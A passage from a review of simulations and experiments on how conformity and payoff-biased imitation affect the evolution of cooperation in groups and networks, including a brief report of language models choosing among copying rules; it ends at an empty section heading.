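The simulation followed 128 groups over 2,000 years. Each agent was either a conformist, which always adopted its group's most common strategy, or a payoff-biased imitator. Newborns inherited a parent's learning rule, and agents with higher payoffs were more likely to become parents. The possible strategies were to defect, to cooperate, and to cooperate and punish defectors. Each year, groups met in pairs, and each pair had a 1.5% chance of going to war. The group with fewer defectors was more likely to win, and a group with none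 always defeated a group made up entirely of defectors. The winning group then split in two and took over the loser's site.

Payoff-biased imitators could not maintain cooperation in an isolated group, even if punishers were common at first. Punishment eliminated defection whenever an agent tried it, but punishing also lowered the punishers' own payoffs, so they became less common relative to agents that cooperated without punishing. Cooperating reduced an agent's payoff by 0.2, and being punished by the whole group reduced it by 0.8. Once fewer than a quarter of the members were punishers, defecting therefore gave a higher payoff than cooperating, and defection took over.

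Conformists prevented this erosion because they kept punishing as long as punishment was the most common strategy. They also gained from conforming, because a conformist that moved from a defecting group to a punishing one switched strategies at once and avoided punishment. Conformity and cooperation spread together in the simulations, even when Guzmán and colleagues removed punishment. With punishment available, cooperation increased with group size, and it remained high in groups of up to 1,024 when migration was five times as common or war half as common.

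In each simulation, one group began with only conformist punishers and every other group with only defecting payoff-biased imitators. The results show that conformity and punishment can spread by conquest once a whole group has them, but not how the first group came to have them.

### Keeping groups different

Competition between groups can favour cooperation only if some groups cooperate more than others. Migration reduces these differences by mixing people between groups. Conformity helps preserve them, since newcomers tend to adopt whatever is common in the group they join.

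Mesoudi (2018), in *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, measured how much conformity is needed to keep groups different despite migration. In one model, five groups started with five different customs that did not affect payoffs. Mesoudi tracked F_ST, a statistic that is 1 when all the variation lies between groups and 0 when the groups have the same mix of customs. When 10% of people moved in each time step and newcomers copied without bias, F_ST fell from 1 to 0 within 30 steps. It settled at about 0.35 if learners observed five people and conformed at a strength of 0.2, on a scale where 1 means always following the majority. For comparison, the average F_ST for answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes, is 0.08.

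Whether groups stay different also depends on how many people each learner observes. At a migration rate of 30%, learners who observed only three people could not preserve any differences, however strongly they conformed.

### Starting from one cooperator

Molleman and colleagues doubt that conformity helps cooperation spread between groups. They modelled 1,000 agents in 10 to 200 groups of equal size, with no punishment and only one cooperator at the start. Agents learned within their groups by the mixture of majority-copying and payoff-biased imitation described earlier. An agent could also compare payoffs with a member of another group and might then copy that member, but such contacts were so rare that a new behaviour had either taken over a group or disappeared from it before the next contact.

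Cooperation thus had to take over the first group starting from a single agent, and then do the same in every other group. The probability that it reached everyone tended to rise with γ, the share of conformist decisions. But a higher γ also makes agents compare payoffs less often, which weakens the pressure towards defection. Molleman and colleagues therefore ran a comparison in which agents copied at random instead of conforming in the same share of decisions. Cooperation spread more easily with random copying than with conformity across the whole range of settings.

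Conformity and payoffs both push the first cooperator in a group back to defection. In the 30-agent group from the previous section, a lone cooperator has about a 0.002% chance of taking over if half of all decisions are conformist. If agents copy at random in those decisions instead, the same formulas give about 0.2%.

The opposing conclusions come from different assumptions:

| | Where cooperation starts | How it spreads between groups | Punishment |
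|---|---|---|---|
| Henrich and Boyd | Already common in one group | Agents copy better-off members of neighbouring groups | Several stages |
| Guzmán and colleagues | One whole group of conformist punishers | A victorious group replaces the loser | Present in the main model |
| Molleman and colleagues | One agent | Agents rarely copy outsiders, and only one at a time | None |

Molleman, Quiñones and Weissing (2013), in *Cultural evolution of cooperation*, compared two ways behaviour can spread between groups in one simulation. In some runs, an agent that saw a better-performing group copied one randomly chosen member of it. In others, the entire worse-performing group became an exact copy of the better one. They made full replacement proportionally rarer, so that the expected number of agents changing at each step was the same. Conformity hampered or even prevented the evolution of cooperation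 when agents copied individual outsiders, but could help it when whole groups were replaced. When a cooperative group is copied whole, the new group starts with a cooperative majority, which conformity then helps to maintain.

Henrich and Boyd's proposal lies between these cases. They also expect behaviour to spread through individual copying, but they cite work in which such copying is frequent enough to convert neighbouring groups. If many members of a defecting group copy cooperative outsiders at about the same time, they can raise cooperation above the group's tipping share. Cooperators that appear one at a time, each long after the previous one has returned to defecting, can do this only by luck. The frequency of contact between groups therefore matters as much as the strength of conformity.

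### Copying success where defectors pay

Punishment also changes what payoff-biased imitation does. In a second model, Mesoudi considers a group of cooperators who punish defectors. Each cooperator pays c to benefit the group. Punishing costs a cooperator u times the share of defectors, and a defector loses v times the share of cooperators. With p as the share of cooperators and b as the benefit from each, payoffs are

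cooperator: 1 + bp − c − u(1−p)

defector: 1 + bp − vp

Setting the two payoffs equal gives a tipping share of (c+u)/(v+u). In Mesoudi's main example, c is 0.2, u is 0.1 and v is 0.5, so cooperators earn more than defectors once they are in the majority. Harsher punishment, with v at 1, lowers the tipping share to 27%, while v at 0.3 raises it to 75%. If v is smaller than c, defectors always earn more.

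Mesoudi then let defectors move in from outside, at a rate that increased with the group's prosperity up to 10% per time step. Without any learning, cooperation eventually disappeared. Payoff-biased imitation preserved it if agents copied success often enough, because newcomers saw that defectors earned less and switched to cooperating. Conformity had a similar effect, but harsher punishment makes only payoff-biased imitation more protective, because conformity's tipping share is always one half.

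Cooperation survived the 10% migration when conformity had a strength of about 0.4 and learners observed five people. Conformity at a strength of 0.1 was worse than none, as cooperation disappeared within about 100 time steps instead of several thousand. Once defectors became the majority, conformists helped to eliminate the remaining cooperators.

Mesoudi leaves out cooperators who do not punish, assuming that some other mechanism keeps them away. These second-order free riders undermined punishment among payoff-biased imitators in the simulations of Guzmán and colleagues. The case for payoff-biased imitation is therefore strongest where punishers gain something from punishing or an outside institution punishes for them. Where punishment is voluntary, the small amount of conformity Henrich and Boyd propose helps sustain it in a way that payoff-biased imitation alone does not.

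Payoff-biased imitation can also keep groups different from one another, which weakens the case for favouring conformity. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, simulated 500 groups of 100 agents with two behaviours, each of which paid more when it was common in the group. Agents copied successful agents and drew 2% of their role models from other groups. Half of the groups began with one behaviour and half with the other. The share of variation that lay between groups fell from 100% to about 20% when agents reacted weakly to payoffs, but settled at about 80% when they reacted strongly.

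The simulation was a reply to Lehmann, Feldman and their co-authors, who had argued that cultural learning can make altruism harder to evolve. Their models assumed either that learning was weak compared with mixing between groups or that groups mixed completely in every generation. Boyd and colleagues accept that those assumptions lead to different conclusions, but argue that evidence of rapid cultural change fits strong learning better. Their own result requires each behaviour to be advantageous when it is common. Punishment can create this condition, but in a plain social dilemma strong payoff-biased imitation would make every group defect faster.

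### Copying successful groups

In a social dilemma, copying the most successful individual favors defection, while copying members of the most successful group favors cooperation. Suppose two groups have four members each, and each contribution of 1 is doubled and split equally within the group. In the first group, three members contribute and earn 0.5 each, while the defector earns 1.5. In the second, one member contributes and loses 0.5, while the three defectors earn 0.5 each. The first group has the higher average payoff, 0.75 against 0.25, but its most successful member is a defector. An agent that picks the better group and then copies a random member will probably copy a cooperator.

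*When groups attract*, by Dini Wang and colleagues, compares three rules for copying other agents. Each agent belongs to k groups of g members and plays a public goods game in all of them. To update its behaviour, an agent selects one of its groups, then a member of that group to copy. The rules differ in whether each selection is random or biased towards higher payoffs. Agents also occasionally switch behaviour at random, so neither cooperation nor defection disappears for good.

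Wang and colleagues calculated how productive contributions must be for cooperators to make up more than half of the population in the long run. They measure productivity by R, which is the game's multiplication factor divided by the group size. Contributors get back R units for each unit they contribute, so contributing is a sacrifice whenever R is below 1.

| What the agent selects by success | Threshold for R in a large population | Threshold with k = 2 and g = 4 | Average for five political networks |
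|---|---|---|---|
| The individual | 1 | 1 | 1.207 |
| The group and the individual | (kg+k)/(kg+k+g−1) | 0.77 | 0.846 |
| The group | k/(k+g−1) | 0.4 | 0.103 |

Agents that look for successful individuals thus favour cooperation only when it is no longer a sacrifice. If each agent belongs to two groups of four, contributions would have to be multiplied by more than 4. For agents that look for successful groups, a multiplier slightly above 1.6 is enough. This threshold rises if agents belong to more groups, because a neighbour's behaviour then has less influence on how any one group compares with the others. If each agent belongs to ten groups of four, the threshold is about 3.1, or 0.77 times the group size.

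The political networks come from records of who sponsored bills and sat on committees together in the US Congress. In these networks, copying successful individuals needs an average R of 1.207, about twelve times the 0.103 needed for copying members of successful groups. Copying members of successful groups also had the lowest threshold in all 24 real networks that Wang and colleagues examined, including networks of co-authors, email users and schoolchildren. These figures are the model's predictions for real patterns of contact, and nobody observed the legislators copying one another.

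Under the successful rule, agents favor groups with higher payoffs, then copy members of the chosen group without bias. This is close to the comparison case of Molleman and colleagues, in which random copying within groups helped cooperation more than conformity did. In both models, cooperation benefits when agents notice which groups prosper and give little weight to who earns most within them.

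The rule needs several groups to compare, and it reduces to random copying if everyone belongs to a single group. Connecting separate groups through one shared member can restore the advantage, with groups of about seven doing best in the example with many connected groups. The thresholds assume that payoffs influence copying only weakly. The combined rule looks better in the large-population formula than in small populations. Among 12,082 networks of six to eight agents, it brought the threshold below 1 in only 0.14% of cases, compared with 99.69% for selecting by group alone.

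Wang and colleagues also let agents copy each other's learning rules along with their behaviour. Cooperators were then more likely to use the group-based rule, because agents using the other two rules switched to defection more often. The effect was modest. In a network of historians who had published together, cooperators with the group-based rule made up 15.1% of the population, compared with 12.8% and 12.7% for those with the other two. Cooperators of all kinds still made up only about 41%.

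### Which rule language models choose

Wang and colleagues also had six language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Mistral Medium) choose between the three rules, two at a time. Each model made 300 choices in each setting. The researchers used these choices to rank the rules by Elo score, which is also used to rank chess players based on whom they beat. The combined rule ranked first on average, selecting by individual success came second, and selecting by group success, the best rule for cooperation, came last.

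Telling the models that they were contributors or non-contributors in a public goods game generally strengthened their preference for the combined rule, especially among contributors. In a separate test, the researchers assigned each model an outlook and asked whether it would contribute. Models with an individual-oriented outlook were the least likely to contribute.

Wang and colleagues suggest that language models favour the combined rule because they tend to use all the information available. The test can't show whether this explanation is right. Three pairs of rules in two possible orders give only six different questions per setting, unless the wording also varied, and the researchers had set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible. The 300 choices may therefore provide much less evidence than 300 independent answers would. If agents did act on the stated preference,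 cooperation in the political networks would require an R of 0.846 instead of 0.103. Experiments in which language-model agents play the games themselves are needed to find out how they respond to actual punishment, or to the success or failure of small groups.

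## Conformists and payoff-seekers on networks

Cooperators do better when they mostly meet one another, and a network can make this happen without dividing agents into groups. Each agent has links to a few neighbours, plays only with them and copies only them. Unlike in a well-mixed population, copying success then need not eliminate cooperation in a one-off dilemma, and conformity can help cooperators that start as a minority. The strength of these effects depends on the shape of the network, above all on whether some agents have many more links than others.

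### Clusters under the payoff rule

*Evolutionary game theory* traces network reciprocity to a 1992 paper by Martin Nowak and Robert May, in which cooperators survived on a grid. Their agents used unconditional imitation, in which each agent copies its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than it did. In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008), this was the only rule tested under which spatial structure substantially increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, the benefit was much more robust to changes in the rule. In a snowdrift game, a grid raises cooperation when the temptation to defect is low and lowers it when the temptation is high. The effect reverses at a temptation of about 1.7 under unconditional imitation, but at about 1.15 if agents pick a random neighbour and copy it with a probability proportional to its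 lead in payoff.

Szolnoki and Perc use the Fermi rule and start the grid game described earlier with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors placed at random. In their baseline, which has no conformists, 64% of agents end up cooperating when the temptation, T, is 1, the value at which exploiting a cooperator yields no higher payoff than cooperating with it. No cooperators survive once T exceeds 1.037.

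The shape of clusters helps to explain why so little temptation is enough. A straight border favours cooperators, as in the earlier example, but a border does not stay straight when agents switch one at a time, and a rougher border lets defectors exploit more cooperators. If a single defector on the border switches, the new cooperator sticks out from the block, touches only one other cooperator and earns 1. The defectors on either side of it now touch two cooperators each and earn 2T, so the new cooperator will almost certainly switch back if it samples one of them. A defector that has cut into the block touches three cooperators and earns 3T, more than any of those three can earn.

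### Conformists smooth the border, payoff-seekers move it

Szolnoki and Perc then make a randomly chosen fraction ρ (rho) of the agents permanent conformists and leave the rest as payoff-seekers. In a well-mixed population, cooperation never averages more than 50%, because the payoff-seekers all defect and the conformists are as likely to settle on defection as on cooperation.

On the grid, conformists smooth out the irregularities in the border between cooperators and defectors that help defectors. A conformist cooperator on a straight border has three cooperating neighbours and keeps cooperating. One that sticks out from a block of cooperators has three defecting neighbours and switches to defection. A conformist defector that has cut into the block has three cooperating neighbours, so it switches to cooperation however much it earns. Szolnoki and Perc compare the effect to surface tension,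 which pulls a droplet into a smooth shape.

A smooth border is unstable only at steps, where it shifts by one row. The last cooperator before a step and the first defector after it each have two cooperating and two defecting neighbours, so a conformist in either position faces a tie and switches with probability one half. With only conformists, the step would move back and forth at random, and neither side would gain on average.

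Payoff differences bias payoff-seekers at a step. The defector there earns 2T, and one of its neighbours is a cooperator that earns 3 on the straight part of the border. The cooperator at the step earns 2 and is next to that defector. Γ(x) is the Fermi probability that an agent copies the neighbour it samples when the agent earns x more than that neighbour.

When payoff-seekers are rare, a step will usually have at most one of them. Szolnoki and Perc add up the two possible cases:

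change in cooperation = [Γ(2T − 3) − 1/2] + [1/2 − Γ(2 − 2T)]

In the left bracket, the defector is the payoff-seeker. It becomes a cooperator with probability Γ(2T − 3), while the conformist cooperator beside it defects with probability one half. In the right bracket the roles are reversed. The halves cancel, which leaves

change in cooperation = Γ(2T − 3) − Γ(2 − 2T)

Since Γ decreases as x increases, this is positive if 2T − 3 < 2 − 2T, so cooperation increases when T is below 1.25 and decreases when T is above it. For example, at T = 1.1 and K = 0.1, the payoff-seeking defector would switch 99.97% of the time after sampling the cooperator, and the payoff-seeking cooperator would switch about 88% of the time after sampling the defector.

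The equation also depends on conformists ignoring earnings. A defector's high earnings do not lead neighboring conformists to copy it, whereas in a population of payoff-seekers they would cause defection to spread.

In the simulations, cooperators dominate up to a temptation of about 1.5 if there are enough conformists. The equation explains why the outcome switches sharply from cooperation to defection, but it puts the switch at too low a temptation. It includes only the most likely moves on a nearly straight border. At a temptation of 1.5, the defector at a step earns 2T = 3, the same as the cooperator, and this simpler comparison may predict the switch better.

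In one run with T at 1.45 and 81% conformists, defectors spread quickly from the random start until only a small group of cooperators was left. That group became compact, its border became smooth, and it then grew until cooperators occupied nearly the whole grid. Stopping the run early would have made it look as if cooperation was dying out.

Average cooperation can exceed 50% only if the population includes at least a few payoff-seekers. If everyone conforms, neither cooperation nor defection has an advantage, and the population ends in full cooperation half the time and in full defection the other half. At intermediate temptations, average cooperation rises as conformists replace payoff-seekers, but drops back to 50% when the last payoff-seekers disappear.

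Szolnoki and Perc found a similar pattern in the donation game, where a cooperator that meets a defector takes a loss instead of gaining nothing. Network reciprocity alone sustains practically no cooperation in this game once T exceeds 1. *Conformity-Driven Agents Support Ordered Phases in the Spatial Public Goods Game* (2016) extends the mix of conformists and payoff-seekers to group games. Conformists again generally favoured uniformly cooperative populations, although in some settings the same conditions could lead to either full cooperation or full defection.

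### Networks with hubs

Every agent on a square grid has four neighbours, but in a scale-free network most agents have few links and a small number of hubs have very many. Such a network forms when newcomers prefer to link to agents that already have many links. Peña, Volken and colleagues (2009), in *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks*, compared scale-free networks with rings, where each agent is linked to its nearest neighbours on both sides. Each population had 10,000 agents, usually with half cooperating at the start. Every agent mixed the two rules, and γ is again the share of conformist decisions.

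On rings, conformity increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and let cooperation survive stronger temptation to defect. With eight links per agent, conformity helped cooperators even when they started as a minority, whereas in a well-mixed population, cooperators in a social dilemma need a majority for conformity to help them take over.

Scale-free networks strongly favour cooperation when agents follow payoffs alone, because of how hubs influence their neighbours. Peña and colleagues added up each agent's payoffs from all its games, so a hub usually earns far more than its neighbours and they copy it. If the hub defects, its neighbours start to defect too, and its earnings fall. In one of their simulations, the share of cooperators among a defecting hub's neighbours dropped from about half to about 30%. With its earnings reduced, the hub then copied a cooperator and began to spread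 cooperation. Each neighbour it converted raised its earnings and made it less likely to switch back to defection.

Conformity breaks this loop because it lets hubs copy neighbours that earn much less. A cooperating hub with 100 neighbours, of which 60 defect, earns 40. If T is 1.35, a defector with eight links earns at most 8 × 1.35 = 10.8, so the hub never copies it under the payoff rule. In the conformist rule of Peña and colleagues, an agent samples a neighbour and copies it with a probability equal to the majority that the neighbour's strategy holds among the agent's neighbours, here (60 − 40)/100, or 20%. If one decision in ten is conformist, the hub switches to defection with probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.2% per round. The chance that it switches within 100 rounds is about 70%, even if no more of its neighbours turn to defection.

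The timing makes this worse, because cooperation usually declines at the start of a simulation, before clusters have formed. Hubs are therefore most likely to be among defectors while the outcome is still undecided. In a run with γ at 0.1, the best-connected hub began as a cooperator. Many of its neighbours soon defected, and the hub followed around round 100. Shortly afterwards, no cooperators remained around it.

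At a temptation of 1.35 and an average of eight links per agent, the share of cooperators settled around 90% when agents followed only payoffs. With conformity, each population soon went to either full cooperation or full defection. Once γ reached 0.2, cooperation was on average no more common on these scale-free networks than on rings.

The title of Peña and colleagues' paper is a little too general, however. With an average of four links and γ below 0.3, conformity raised cooperation on scale-free networks at every temptation. With more links or more conformity, it reduced cooperation only at higher temptations. The starting share of cooperators also mattered much more than on rings. Starting with 55% cooperators instead of 45% could change the outcome completely.

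Pure conformists also behaved differently on the two networks. On a ring with up to 12 links per agent, they could remain divided into blocks of cooperators and defectors indefinitely. In the model of Peña and colleagues, an agent with as many cooperating as defecting neighbours keeps its current behaviour, so the borders between blocks can stop moving. In Szolnoki and Perc's model, such an agent picks either behaviour with equal probability, which keeps the borders moving until one behaviour has taken over. On scale-free networks with an average of more than five links per agent, populations became uniform even when tied agents kept their current behaviour.

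### Dividing payoffs by the number of links

Szolnoki and Perc also tested a scale-free network with an average of four links per player. When they added up each player's payoffs across its links, conformists made no difference or slightly reduced cooperation. They point to another danger, which is a defecting hub that is a permanent conformist. Its many followers defect too, so it is always in the majority and has no reason to change. Without conformity, a defecting hub would usually weaken and eventually switch to cooperating.

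They then divided each agent's payoff by its number of links. This is partly justified, because adding up payoffs assumes that maintaining hundreds of relationships doesn't reduce a hub's payoff. Conformists now increased cooperation on the scale-free network much as they had on the grid. But dividing payoffs also removes the hubs' advantage in earnings, so cooperation among payoff-seekers alone falls to roughly the level found on regular grids. Conformists then restore some of the lost cooperation. The result does not show that conformity is harmless where hubs earn more.

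A more direct remedy is to keep hubs from conforming. Szolnoki and Perc (2016), in *Leaders should not be conformists in evolutionary social dilemmas*, varied which agents conformed. In one version, agents with more links were more likely to be conformists. In another they were less likely, so most conformists were agents with few links. Cooperation was highest in the second version and intermediate when conformists were chosen at random. When hubs conformed, most of the benefit disappeared.

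The advantage of conforming followers appeared on both scale-free networks and random networks, whose links are spread more evenly, and it did not depend on dividing payoffs by the number of links. It also appeared on a square grid, even though every agent had four neighbours. On the grid, a few agents were much more likely than others to be copied when they were successful, and cooperation was higher when these influential agents followed payoffs and the others conformed. The two rules seem to work best together when the agents that many others copy can still respond to payoffs.

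### One model on three networks

Most of these models sort agents into two types or give everyone the same mixture of rules. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues, posted July 2026) instead gives each agent its own permanent weight on payoffs, w, between 0 and 1, and a weight of 1 − w on the local norm. The paper is useful because the same agents play the same game on three different networks.

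Each population has 1,000 agents with four links on average, and half of them cooperate at the start. The ring lattice links each agent to the two nearest on either side. The small-world network is a similar ring in which each link has a 5% chance of being moved at random, creating shortcuts. The third network is scale-free. Every agent plays one public goods game centred on itself and one centred on each neighbour. A cooperator contributes 1 to each game, and the multiplication factor r ranges from 1 to 5. All groups on the ring have five members, so a cooperator there loses on its own contribution whenever r is below 5.

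After each round, every agent samples a neighbour and copies it with probability

w × (neighbour's lead in payoff/M) + (1 − w) × (share of the neighbourhood that behaves like that neighbour)

The first part is zero if the neighbour does not earn more, and M is the largest possible payoff difference between the agent and its neighbours. In the second part, the agent counts itself in its neighbourhood. The agent can therefore still copy a neighbour whose strategy is in the minority, but the rule is conformist in the strict sense. If agents with w = 0 mixed freely in a large population, a share p² of defectors would switch to cooperation each round and a share (1−p)² of cooperators would switch to defection. The net change in p is p(1−p)(2p−1), the same as under the three-agent rule at full strength.

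Manfredi and colleagues drew the weights from three distributions. The average weight on payoffs was about 91% in the first, 50% in the second (where all values were equally likely), and 9% in the third. They also ran a version without conformity. For each setting, the table gives the final share of cooperators, averaged over 300 runs.

| Network and value of r | Payoffs only | Weak conformity (9% on average) | Medium conformity (50%) | Strong conformity (91%) |
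|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring lattice, r = 3 | 69.5% | 81.4% | 86.9% | 100% |
| Ring lattice, r = 4 | 98.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Small-world, r = 3 | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Small-world, r = 4 | 91.6% | 100% | 100% | 98.9% |
| Scale-free, r = 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.0% |
| Scale-free, r = 3 | 70.3% | 67.8% | 33.3% | 42.7% |
| Scale-free, r = 4 | 100% | 100% | 71.4% | 48.7% |
| Scale-free, r = 5 | 100% | 100% | 98.3% | 54.0% |

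On the ring lattice, conformity helps at r = 3 and removes the last defectors at r = 4, which are very hard to remove through payoffs alone. A single defector among cooperators takes part in five games with four contributors each and earns 4r, while its best-paid neighbour earns 4.4r − 5. At r = 4 the defector earns 16 and the neighbour 12.6, and the defector would have no payoff reason to switch unless r exceeded 12.5. Conformity can make it switch immediately, because four of the five agents in its neighbourhood cooperate. If it gives equal weight to payoffs and conformity, it switches with a probability of 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, in each round.

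Cooperation at r = 3 is most reliable when conformity is strongest, which fits the earlier finding that a little attention to payoffs is enough to tip the borders on a grid. At r = 1 and r = 2, cooperation disappears on the ring whatever the weights, so conformity does not sustain it when contributions return very little. The exact figures for r = 3 warrant some caution because the standard deviations that Manfredi and colleagues give do not fit the averages. One of them is 0.374 for an average of 1.000, although a share that averages 100% cannot vary.

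Relocating a few of the ring's links to make a small-world network affects cooperation more than any change in the copying rule. Without conformity, cooperation at r = 3 falls from 69.5% on the ring to 1.1% on the small-world network. Manfredi and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts make clusters of cooperators less compact and easier for defectors to invade. On this network, conformity mostly eliminates the few surviving cooperators at r = 3 and the few surviving defectors at r = 4. It occasionally reverses the direction set by payoffs, but only when it is strong.

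On the scale-free network, every population with conformity ended in full cooperation or full defection. The 33.3% for medium conformity at r = 3 therefore means that about one run in three reached full cooperation, not that a third of agents cooperated in each run. Weak conformity caused almost no drop in average cooperation, while medium conformity cut it by more than half. Agents added up their payoffs, so hubs had their usual advantage, but the weight an agent gave to conformity over payoffs did not depend on its number of links. In the medium setting, about half of the hubs would have given more weight to their neighbours' choices than to payoffs.

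Strong conformity brings the outcome close to a coin toss, so much of the advantage of favourable conditions is lost. Raising r from 3 to 5 makes contributing far more productive but increases cooperation only from 42.7% to 54.0%. Ignoring payoffs can still give cooperation a chance when conditions are unfavourable. At r = 2, where payoffs alone always led to defection, a fifth of the populations reached full cooperation.

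### When agents copy the rule as well

So far the modeller has fixed how many agents conform, which leaves open whether conformists would remain if agents could also change how they learn. Szolnoki and Chen (2018), in *Competition and partnership between conformity and payoff-based imitations in social dilemmas*, let the two rules compete on a square grid. Half of the agents start as conformists and half as payoff-seekers, independently of whether they cooperate. Each agent revises its behaviour using its own rule. Separately, it may copy a neighbour's rule, and all agents use the Fermi formula for this, so conformity can spread only if conformists earn well.

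Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0. The game depends on T, the payoff of a defector that meets a cooperator, and S, the payoff of that cooperator. In the snowdrift game, where T is above 1 and S is positive, competition between the rules greatly enlarged the range of payoffs that led to full cooperation. This happened because a block of conformist cooperators earns the full reward for mutual cooperation, so payoff-seekers at its edge become conformists, while a block of conformist defectors earns nothing and attracts nobody. Conformity therefore spreads mainly together with cooperation here, although it favours neither behaviour by itself.

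In one simulation, with T = 1.4 and S = 0.4, the grid started with separate patches of all four kinds of agent. Payoff-seeking cooperators and defectors formed a stable mixture that spread over the patches of pure defectors. Conformist cooperators then slowly replaced the mixture across the whole grid. This reverses the earlier result for a well-mixed snowdrift game, where moderate conformity can destroy cooperation that payoffs would have maintained.

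Payoff-seekers outcompete conformists in the snowdrift game when T and S are high. A cooperator and a defector that meet earn T + S between them, while two cooperators earn 2. If T is 1.6 and S is 0.7, the mixed pair earns 2.3, so full cooperation is not the best outcome for the population. Payoff-seekers can arrange themselves in mixed pairs, whereas conformists make their neighbourhood uniform. As payoff-seeking spreads, it prevents full cooperation.

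In the stag hunt, where T is below 1 and S is negative, the two kinds of cooperator helped each other. Szolnoki and Chen set T to 0.89 and S to −0.3, values at which a population of only payoff-seekers ends in full defection. They put payoff-seekers on one half of the grid and conformists on the other. Defectors seemed to be winning on both sides until conformist and payoff-seeking cooperators mixed. Conformists surrounded by cooperators resisted the payoff-seeking defectors, and payoff-seeking cooperators disrupted the smooth borders that conformist defectors needed in order to advance. The two kinds of defector gained no comparable benefit from each other, and the mixed cooperators eventually took over the grid.

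In the prisoner's dilemma, with T above 1 and S clearly negative, both kinds of cooperator still died out soon after a random start, much as they do when everyone follows payoffs. In Szolnoki and Perc's donation game, cooperators could dominate a true prisoner's dilemma on the same kind of grid, but only with a large and permanent majority of conformists. Here only half of the agents conform at the start, and conformists can become more common only by earning more. If cooperators disappear before forming large blocks, conformity never gains the advantage that makes it spread, so there may be too few conformists even though they benefit the whole population.

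Competition among payoff-based rules leads to a similar conclusion. Moyano and Sánchez (2008), in *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 10,000 agents on a square grid copy behaviour and learning rule together, as a package. They tested three rules in pairs:

| Rule | Whom the agent considers | When it copies |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional imitation | The neighbour that earns most | Always, if that neighbour earns more |
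| Replicator rule | One random neighbour | With a probability proportional to the neighbour's lead in payoff |
| Moran rule | A neighbour picked in proportion to its payoff | Always, even if that neighbour earns less |

The replicator rule usually won, although it was worse for cooperation. A population using only this rule lost all its cooperators at any temptation above 1, while one using only unconditional imitation kept some up to a temptation of 1.5. Even when agents could not change their rule, a small minority of replicator agents greatly reduced cooperation among the unconditional imitators.

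Moyano and Sánchez attribute much of the replicator rule's success to inertia. An agent that rarely copies others also rarely gives up its own rule, so cautious rules accumulate. To test this, they allowed Moran agents to update only once every 100 rounds, and these slow agents displaced the replicators that normally beat them. Inertia was only part of the explanation, because slow imitators did not completely displace normal ones. But the test shows that a learning rule can spread for reasons that have little to do with how well its users do or how much they cooperate.

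Cooperation can also survive when agents copy each other's update rules as well as their strategies. At a temptation of 1.2, Moyano and Sánchez mixed 12% unconditional imitators with 88% Moran agents. When the rules were fixed, all cooperators disappeared within about 300 rounds. When agents could also copy rules, the imitators took over and about three quarters of the population ended up cooperating.

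On networks with hubs, the rule that spreads can be the one that supports cooperation. Cardillo, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2010), in *Coevolution of strategies and update rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, ran the same contests on random and scale-free networks of 5,000 agents. The replicator rule again eliminated the Moran rule everywhere. On scale-free networks, it also sustains more cooperation than unconditional imitation does, so its success there helped cooperators. A mixture of these last two rules produced even more cooperation, and cooperation tended to be higher when more agents started out using unconditional imitation, as long as some used the replicator rule.

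*When groups attract* finds that the successful rule and cooperation match more closely when agents can imitate prosperous groups. Across 16,469 artificial networks of 100 agents, the share using the group-based rule tended to rise with the share cooperating, with a rank correlation of 0.75 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For the rule based on individual success, the correlation was −0.77. However, the group-based rule was never far ahead of the others, and on many networks it was the least common of the three. Agents could not copy the majority, so the model does not show whether conformity would have survived alongside the group-based rule.

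The contests therefore do not identify one rule that agents would settle on by themselves. Cardillo and colleagues liken the lasting coexistence of rules in their simulations to the varied behaviour of people playing the prisoner's dilemma on grids, but they also report that none of the available models had matched the results of experiments with people on networks.

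## People and language models in the same cooperation experiments

The agents discussed so far followed copying rules that a modeller gave them. Experimenters can look for such rules in people by showing them what others chose and earned, then recording what they do next. Some people copy high earners, but few behave like the conformist agents. Many cooperate conditionally, a different rule with different effects. Researchers have since had language models play two of the same games.

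### What people look at and what they do next

In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015) had 200 people, mostly students, play several games in groups of five. One was a social dilemma, one a coordination game, and one a game in which the rarer choice paid better. Before each of the 20 rounds, players could pay a small fee for up to four pieces of information, each showing one group member's last choice or last earnings. In 86.7% of all requests, players asked for either the last choices of all four others or the last choices and earnings of two of them.

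Of the 200 people, 145 asked for information at least once in each game. In all three games, 69 of them mostly looked at everyone's choices and 23 mostly looked at choices together with earnings. The other 53 changed focus from game to game.

A month later, the researchers sorted 160 of the participants into 16 groups of people who watched choices, eight groups of people who watched success, and eight mixed groups. In the social dilemma, the groups that watched choices cooperated significantly more than those that watched success, and also earned more. In the first round, before anyone could see what others did, the two types of group had cooperated at nearly the same rate (36% for those who watched choices and 35% for those who watched success).

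People who looked at others' success behaved much as payoff-biased imitation predicts. They tended to switch if the opposite choice had earned others substantially more, and otherwise mostly kept their own choice. Since defection usually earned more, this drew them towards defecting.

People who looked at others' choices did not behave like conformists. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to continue if more of the others had cooperated too. But those who had just defected switched to cooperation about 35% of the time, however many cooperators they saw. A conformist would have switched more often after seeing more cooperators. Conformity should also have pushed each group towards a single behaviour, but these groups stayed at intermediate levels of cooperation.

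Part of their advantage therefore came from a response that involved no copying. Defectors who bought no information returned to cooperating only 16% of the time, less than half as often as those who looked at others' choices. Van den Berg and colleagues reproduced the gap between the groups in a simulation using simplified versions of these responses. This shows that the responses are enough to explain the gap, but the simulation was not an independent test because its numbers came from the same participants.

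### When people can see who earns most

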